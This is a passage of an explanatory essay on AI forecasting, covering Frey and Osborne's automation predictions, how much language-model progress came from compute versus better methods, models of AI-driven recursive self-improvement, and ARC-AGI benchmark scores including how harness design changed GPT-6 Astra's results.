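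A list of the tasks people do now can make a job look safer than it is. Electric street lighting, for example, put lamplighters out of work without automating tasks such as climbing ladders. But reorganising work takes time and money, and some jobs change instead of disappearing when a machine takes over half of their tasks.

Some of the gap also comes from the threshold for high risk. The OECD found that 14 per cent of jobs had a risk above 70 per cent and another 32 per cent had a risk between 50 and 70, so a threshold of 50 would have raised its headline figure to 46 per cent. The Oxford study's Gaussian process gave most occupations a probability near 0 or 1, while the OECD's simpler model put many in the middle, so the choice of 70 affected the OECD's figure much more. Osborne also took part in a 2017 study of job prospects up to 2030, which classed about a fifth of American workers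 as vulnerable.

### Trucks, legal writing and persuasion in late 2026

Frey and Osborne's introduction names two kinds of work that machines would soon do, legal writing and truck driving, and one that they would not, persuading. Their probabilities for related occupations are less tidy:

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.94 |
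| Insurance sales agents | 0.92 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 |
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 |
| Lawyers | 0.035 |

"The Future of Employment" correctly predicted that machines would be able to drive trucks, but its timing was far too early. Thirteen years later, the United States has roughly two million heavy-truck drivers and very few driverless trucks like Aurora's, so employers have automated almost none of this work.

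The forecast for legal writing has been more accurate. Lawyers now use language models to draft contracts, memos and briefs. In a 2025 trial, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without AI tools. The tools made the students faster and improved much of their work, although one of the two tools also introduced more invented material. Law firms now leave a good deal of drafting to these tools but remain responsible for the result. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The number of paralegals has also grown, from about 256,000 in 2010 to more than 360,000 in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

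The forecast was most clearly wrong about machines' ability to **persuade**. In controlled experiments, language models have persuaded people in written conversation at least as well as other people do. Employers have been slower to use this ability. Frey and Osborne report in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers in 2023, and that Amazon used it to push for better terms on smaller contracts while keeping human account managers for leading brands. The law also restricts its use. In 2024 American regulators ruled that calls using AI-generated voices fall under the existing restrictions on robocalls, which generally require the recipient's consent.

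Telemarketers and insurance agents persuade people for a living, but the table gives both a probability of automation above 0.9. Frey and Osborne explained that sales jobs such as telemarketing do not necessarily need much social intelligence. That is reasonable, but it means the forecast treated only demanding persuasion as resistant to automation, and it gave no way to recognise such persuasion except by its scores on the O\*NET scales.

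In two of the three cases, the machines could do much more than employers used them for. The forecast was about technical capability, so machines' ability to persuade is evidence against it even if most salespeople keep their jobs.

### The authors' second look

In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne kept all three bottlenecks but narrowed each. They now thought AI could replace people in many social tasks done remotely. They expected in-person contact to become more valuable, because it builds trust and a language model has no body. For example, they wrote that if AI writes everybody's love letters, doing well on the first date matters more. They expected the jobs of call-centre operators, travel agents and telemarketers to disappear, and people to keep handling long-standing business relationships.

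For perception and manipulation, Frey and Osborne gave more weight to the consequences of mistakes. Because a fatal crash cannot be undone the way a bad paragraph can be edited or deleted, they expected AI to spread more slowly in high-stakes work such as driving than in customer service or warehouses, where engineers can simplify the surroundings. Frey (2023), in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, quotes Osborne as saying that "we can't accept mistakes" in the physical world.

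Frey and Osborne have misjudged driving twice. In 2013 they expected it to be automated soon, and in 2023 they thought the risk of accidents would hold automation back. Waymo's taxi service has since spread to many more cities. The risk of accidents did slow Waymo down, but it also led the company to build the safety record that let it expand.

In the reappraisal, Frey and Osborne also doubted that developers would use much more compute to train language models, because the cost was high, Moore's law might run out around 2025 and the supply of text was limited. They concluded that larger versions of existing models would not do much to extend automation. They were soon wrong about compute, as within two years developers had trained models with more than ten times the compute of GPT-4, the leading model at the time of the reappraisal. It is harder to say how much of the later improvement came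 from that compute, because training methods also changed.

Frey and Osborne restated the argument in October 2023 in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*. They said that generative AI was "not yet an automation technology", because it needed a person to prompt it and then select, check and edit the output. Software agents that work through many steps alone have weakened that argument considerably. Frey's 2025 book, *How Progress Ends*, is more about why some societies keep innovating and others stop than about which jobs machines can do.

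### Can a machine write well?

In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne made two testable claims about creativity. The first was that language models recombine existing work and do not make conceptual leaps. Their example of such a leap was *Fountain*, a urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art. They asked what prompt Duchamp could have given a machine to produce it, and what the machine should have tried to optimise. The second claim was that models trained on huge amounts of ordinary text would write like the average person, so they would compete with average writers but not with the best ones.

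Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested the second claim in 2025, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They asked writers from leading graduate programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, and gave the same task to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. 159 readers, some of them experts, compared passages without knowing which ones people had written.

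When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and lower numbers mean a preference for the human writing. Ordinary readers were more divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and a much larger one for fidelity to the author's style.

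This is evidence against the idea that models can match only average writers. The improvement came from training on a small, carefully chosen set of books rather than from a larger model. Frey and Osborne had said AI would need something close to such a set. But the task suited the models because the researchers had specified whose style to imitate, so neither the people nor the models had to decide what sort of writing was worth doing. Imitating a prize-winning novelist convincingly is also different from developing a new style that later wins prizes, and 450 words is much shorter than a novel.

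Evidence on the best and most varied ideas is less favourable to machines. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, which Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues published in Scientific Reports in 2026, compared several models with 100,000 people. In the main test, each person or model lists ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and software scores how far apart the meanings are. "Cat, algebra, volcano" would score much higher than "cat, dog, hamster".

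GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the participants scored higher on average than any of the models, and the top tenth were further ahead. The models also repeated words from list to list. GPT-4 put "microscope" in about 70 per cent of its lists, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in little more than 1 per cent of theirs. A GPT-4 list could therefore look original on its own but much like the model's other lists. Newer models did not always do better than older ones, so the study gives little support to the idea that more compute reliably makes models more creative.

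This result is limited evidence, because the models were already old when the paper came out and listing unrelated nouns is very different from writing a story. The task tests novelty, which Frey and Osborne considered the easy part, but barely tests value. Comparing many samples from one model with single answers from many people also makes the model look repetitive, since one person asked a hundred times would repeat herself too. The comparison is still relevant to a publisher, because if one model replaced a hundred writers, all hundred manuscripts would come from the same source.

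Employers have already handed some writing over to AI, mostly work where the client knows what she wants. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found in a 2024 study that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers on the website Upwork in exposed occupations such as writing got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. This fits the 2023 forecast that AI would increase competition and push down creative workers' pay before it replaced them. It fits less well with the 2013 forecast, which put the probability of automating writers' work at 0.038, though that figure was for automating the whole occupation, and publishers still commission novels from people.

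## Language models: how much came from more computing and how much from better methods

The language models that can now persuade people and imitate novelists use far more compute than the models of ten years ago. They also use better methods, and it is hard to tell how much those methods would have achieved without the extra compute.

People were debating whether software could keep up with hardware well before language models became useful. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045, based on the exponential growth of computing. Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving, but they thought software would not keep pace, because writing it would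 require a scientific understanding of how people think, and each advance in studying the brain revealed more complexity.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that software often improves faster than hardware. His main example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. This is good evidence against the view that software always lags behind. But the planning problem could be stated exactly and its answer checked, while Allen and Greaves were worried about abilities that nobody knew how to specify.

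The computer scientist Rich Sutton offered a different way around their objection in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He found that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use growing amounts of computing, eventually did much better. If a program can learn from data, nobody has to understand human thought first. Even if Sutton is right, hardware alone is not enough, because somebody has to find a method that can use it.

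### Predicting the next word

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss on that prediction is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word is "mat" and the model gave it a 25 per cent chance, the loss is 1.39. If the model gave it 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69. Training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the average loss over a huge amount of text. A model that spread its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. No model can reach zero, because a sentence such as "She was born in" has many reasonable continuations. Researchers call the part that no model can remove the irreducible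 loss.

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads. A model with a billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, for example by reinforcing answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

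To compare methods, researchers ask how much compute each one needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 300 units and the new one needs 100, the new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 3. The gain can depend on the size of the training run, as in this invented example:

| Loss to reach | Compute with old method | Compute with new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
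| 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 600 | 20 | 30 |

The new method in the table is scale-dependent, so somebody who tested it only on small runs would see only the threefold gain.

### Where did the 22,000-fold gain come from?

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Compute grew about 10-million-fold, so methods contributed a little under 40 per cent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The economist Parker Whitfill has since argued that the estimate could be about ten times too high, because the models with the best methods also tended to have the most compute, as happened with chess programs.

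The estimate also did not show which inventions had produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

Most of the improvements were small. A newer activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each unit in the network responds, gave a gain of 1.17. A better way of representing each token's position in the passage gave 1.44. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67, and moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range gave 1.87. Changing how fast the network learns at different stages of training made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

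The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that reversed four of the changes made since 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts do not fit together. Measuring the engine's importance this way would exaggerate it.

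In total, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers mostly used before 2017. Adding generous estimates from other papers for improvements the experiments had not tested, such as better data, raised the small-scale gain to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is still nearly 300 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grew with scale. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in the passage. The researchers trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the loss above the irreducible level fell in a regular way:

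reducible loss = a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, a is a constant, and α determines how quickly the loss falls. α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. At a total loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute, and at a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times. Extending the lines to the compute that researchers were using in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. The retro transformer improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one, so the small changes since 2017 gave roughly the same gain at every size.

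The other scale-dependent improvement was in how to divide compute between network size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger networks. Under their formula, 100 times the compute would be used to train a network about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. Two years later a DeepMind team found that network and text should grow roughly equally, by about ten times each for the same increase in compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The earlier recommendation was based on small models, for which the two approaches perform similarly, and it wasted more compute as budgets grew.

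At the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the reconstructed gain looks like this:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's budget to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each share is calculated from logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 per cent, since 352 × 3.7 is about 1,300 and the logarithm of 1,300 is 88 per cent of the logarithm of 3,360. The total of 3,360 still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The gap could come from better data, many small inventions or errors in either estimate.

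Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods gave a total gain of perhaps 20-fold to someone limited to 10¹⁶ operations. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement from ten years of Moore's law. On this account, methods improved a great deal, but most of the benefit went to people whose compute was also growing.

Their result also makes any single rate of progress in methods hard to interpret, because the rate depends on the model used for comparison. If a series of ever-larger modern models all use the same methods, their efficiency does not grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer, but it appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with scale.

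### A long way to extrapolate

The largest transformer in these scaling runs had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models. The researchers had to extend their fitted lines across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach 2023 levels, and small errors in the slopes become large over that distance. When they changed the gap between the two values of α by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The estimate of 3,360 is therefore very rough, but the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the conclusion that a few scale-dependent methods dominate is more reliable.

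Even that conclusion depends on the comparison being fair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap or even change the slope, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. The Chinchilla figure comes from a calculation, which assumes that developers really switched from one recipe to the other.

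The study probably understates, in one respect, how much methods depend on scale. It assigns a constant twofold gain to "mixture of experts", a design that passes each token through only part of the network. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites later papers that estimated gains of 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰, both growing with compute. These estimates conflict on the size of the gain, but either would move the design into the scale-dependent group. Forethought was working from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which put the total gain at 21,400-fold by 2025.

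A bigger limitation for assessing judgement is that all these figures measure loss, which is an average over ordinary text. Most of that text needs no judgement to predict, so a model might get better at predicting the next word of a recipe without getting better at noticing that the cook has a nut allergy. Post-training can make a model much more useful at unfamiliar tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, but Gundlach and colleagues left it out.

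### GPT-5 and the case for better methods

Post-training provides the best evidence that ability can rise without larger training runs. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch inferred this because OpenAI had not published the figures. It attributed the drop to OpenAI getting better returns from extra post-training on a smaller model than from an even larger pretraining run. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

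GPT-5 was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. On this scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, in its most thorough setting, scored 2.65. That difference is about a year's progress at the rate the leading models had been improving.

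GPT-5 did not do this on fixed compute, however, because its thorough setting works through a problem at length before answering, which uses more compute per run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to such reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run. Finding better methods also takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, so OpenAI could make one training run smaller while its researchers used more compute overall.

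Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate how fast methods were improving. They assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of

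e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

every year. If this is right, ability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year on fixed training compute, a little over half the actual rate of 0.55.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. If more compute helps only a little, better methods must explain most of the improvement. Ho and colleagues had only three usable families of four models each. One family implied that the compute needed was falling 4-fold a year, and another implied 20-fold. The full range ran from 1, meaning no progress in methods, to 50.

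They also assumed that a better method gives the same gain at every scale, because they did not have enough data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues reject this assumption. A method whose gain depends on scale would raise k as well as b, and the formula would then attribute to methods alone some progress that also needed more compute. The sixfold figure shows that methods mattered a great deal while compute was growing, but it is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if compute had stopped growing.

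### AI that improves its own methods

Whether methods can advance on fixed hardware matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. That AI might find better methods, become more capable and find still better ones without any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the fullest case that this could happen. It assumes AI that can already do every part of the research, which today's systems cannot do.

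Forethought explains the idea with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two AI researchers. Better ideas are harder to find, so the next doubling needs more papers, and the outcome depends on how many more:

| | Papers needed for successive doublings | Time each doubling takes |
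|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 months |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months |

In the second case, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 8 months in total, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. Forethought does not expect this to happen, because physical limits would prevent it, but it thinks there could be a lot of progress before those limits are reached.

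Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling of all the research done so far yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. Forethought calls the number of efficiency doublings the "returns to software research". It cites estimates from Epoch of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 1.1 for linear programming, the field of Kurzweil's planning problem. The estimate for computer chess is 0.8, which would mean progress slows down. Forethought's best guess for AI software, counting new capabilities as well as efficiency, is between 1 and 4.

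All of those estimates come from periods when researchers had more and more compute for experiments. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed, a range that includes both outcomes. It also gives reasons why progress might continue anyway. More efficient software lets each experiment use less compute. AI researchers could plan experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

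The work by Gundlach and colleagues seems to weaken the argument about small experiments. Extrapolation works well for predicting how a known method will perform at a larger size, but less well for choosing between methods whose ranking may change with scale. Kaplan's team extrapolated from small models and recommended a budget that wasted compute on large ones. A careful AI researcher might avoid that mistake by comparing slopes as well as scores, but would need large enough runs to measure the slopes.

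### Two models with compute held fixed

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use two very simple models to show how much depends on this. Let A be the quality of the methods and T the training compute. In the usual model, ability is A × T. In the alternative, ability is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller, so methods that are too advanced for the available compute add nothing. With T fixed at 10, the models give:

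| Quality of methods, A | Ability if it equals A × T | Ability if it equals min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The two are indistinguishable up to A = 10. After that, the first keeps rising, while the second stays at T², or 100, however much the methods improve. Only more hardware can raise this limit. If T doubles to 20, the limit rises to 400.

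Which of these models is right also matters for proposals to slow AI down by limiting the size of the largest training runs. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year at any scale, then after five years a developer within the limit could match a run that would originally have needed 243 times as much compute. If the gains depend on scale, the limit would remain much more effective, as Forethought notes.

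Cunningham and colleagues present the second model as an extreme case, and it does exaggerate. Even on very small runs, a modern transformer needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, so methods designed for large computers can still help on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues also write that the results of Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the first model is wrong, which is too strong a claim for an extrapolation from networks of 29 million parameters. The truth is probably between the two models, with better methods bringing real but shrinking gains until compute increases.

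Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or compute. They multiply three quantities: how much methods improve in response to research, how much research improves in response to more capable AI, and how much AI's capabilities improve in response to better methods. If the product is more than 1, progress accelerates by itself.

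Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They set the third at 6.5, using a rescaled version of the ability scale that Ho and colleagues built. For the loop to sustain itself, the second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the scale must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and a fourfold improvement over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The loop therefore does not yet sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger and do not rule out that it soon will.

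They call this a rough calculation, and the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. How productive users feel also doesn't measure how well AI agents now do research. The threshold also depends on efficiency tripling each year, a rate from the period when compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a rate of only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, from Gundlach and colleagues. Using that rate in the same formula raises the threshold from 15 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

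### Did methods need scale, or did researchers just have it?

The best reply to all this, from the same appendix, is that researchers may have found methods that need a lot of compute because they had a lot of compute. They had little reason to look for methods that would keep improving small models, since they could train a bigger one next year. If compute stopped growing, or if somebody told an AI system to improve itself on fixed hardware, the researchers or the system might look for methods that make better use of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that university laboratories, which have much less compute than companies, already do this to some extent.

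If they are right, past progress is weaker evidence than it seems about a world with fixed compute. Researchers were looking for methods that worked on ever-larger machines, and we don't know how many good methods for small machines they overlooked.

A footnote in their paper suggests that they overlooked quite a lot. It says that better methods cut the time needed to train a model to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs explains none of this gain. GPT-2 was also small by today's standards. The gain is far larger than the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues would lead us to expect from improvements made after 2017.

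The two results are not strictly comparable. The figure in the footnote is for training time, which also falls when programmers use a chip more efficiently without reducing the number of operations, and some of the gain may come from better data. But people have worked hard on reaching GPT-2's loss quickly, partly as a public contest, and they kept finding improvements long after the leading companies had moved on to much larger models. We would expect roughly this if researchers had neglected small-scale methods rather than exhausted them. However, the gain is in how quickly a model reaches a level of ability that a 2019 model already had, and nobody has shown that the same effort could give a model of GPT-2's size the judgement of a much larger one.

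## The ARC-AGI puzzles, built to test handling of the unfamiliar

A model can get better at predicting ordinary text without getting better at handling unfamiliar problems. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed a set of puzzles to test how well AI systems handle such problems. The series, now called ARC-AGI, has grown to three sets. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Chollet and his colleagues define as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

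### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so she could probably learn other things too. But developers can give a program skill by writing in their own knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that lists a vast number of situations in a video game, with a good move for each. The program finds the listed situation most like the current one and makes that move. With enough entries it would play very well, but it would be useless at any other game.

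He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it has not prepared for. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is roughly how much the test demands beyond what practice has taught. Suppose two programs start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same task. If one needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 90, the first scores five times as high, because 100/20 = 5. Chollet expressed these quantities through the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is more a guide to designing tests than a way of scoring them.

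Chollet did not claim that this was the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. The definition also covers only part of judgement, because it concerns unfamiliar tasks but not underspecified ones.

### Coloured grids

Each puzzle in the first set shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In the second, the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver then gets a new grid and must draw the result, choosing its size and the colour of every cell, and the answer is wrong if any cell is wrong.

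Other puzzles involve extending a line that bounces off obstacles, or picking out the most common shape. Chollet tried to require only knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that small collections can be counted. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private. Three people with high IQs solved every puzzle between them.

The second set, from March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle or uses shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need an average of about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first set and 300 seconds for one in the second. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests and competitions, tested the second set on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable.

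### Bigger models, then longer reasoning

Larger language models made almost no progress on the first set of puzzles for four years. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A much cruder program won a competition in 2020 with about 20 per cent by trying combinations of hand-written operations on the grids. In March 2026, the latest models still did poorly if they answered without reasoning first. This is strong evidence that compute can grow a great deal without improving performance on unfamiliar tasks, at least while the method stays the same.

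The breakthrough came in December 2024 with a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize ran it on 100 private puzzles at two levels of compute:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

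The higher setting used about 172 times as much compute and cut the failure rate from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. Both runs used the same model, so the improvement came from the extra compute. But it took more than seven doublings of compute to roughly halve the failures, and the jump from GPT-4o's score of 5 per cent to o3's 75.7 per cent at the lower setting was far larger. Chollet attributed that jump to the new method. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. He thought earlier models could only retrieve a stored procedure and apply it, whereas o3 could combine several into a new one, though he admitted he was speculating about how it worked.

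The jump was not a gain on fixed compute, however, because o3 produced about 56,000 tokens per attempt even at the lower setting.

There are two reasons to be careful with o3's score. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. A combination of much cheaper competition programs could also score 81 per cent on private puzzles from the first set, so a high score did not require a general-purpose model.

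The second set reopened the gap. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025, a different model from the preview, scored only about 3 per cent on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition reached 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle. The winner was a small model, trained on artificial puzzles, that trained further on each test puzzle's examples before answering. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

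### Games without instructions

The third set, from March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a typical person who finished the level. Time spent thinking does not count. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)² = 25 per cent for that level. The testers stop the model once it has taken five times as many actions as the person. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then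 gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40 per cent.

Ten people tried each game, and the designers could keep it if at least two finished. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible given how the designers chose the games.

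The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent, though it had scored above 90 per cent on both earlier sets, a gap Alberto found striking in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Its skill at the grid puzzles had given it little ability to play the games. Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

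### One model, two scores

On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score for Astra, 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the notes the model writes but discards the model's private reasoning after each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to keep that reasoning and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

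The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also vary with how much reasoning the testers asked for:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost of run | Provider Adapter | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
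| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning usually raised the score with the standard harness but made very little difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Across the 55 games in the private set, the best standard run cost about $475 a game and the best adapter run about $342. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

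OpenAI had seen the same effect in July. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. The official harness had been dropping the oldest material once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 40 pictures. The harness also discarded the model's reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh before every move.

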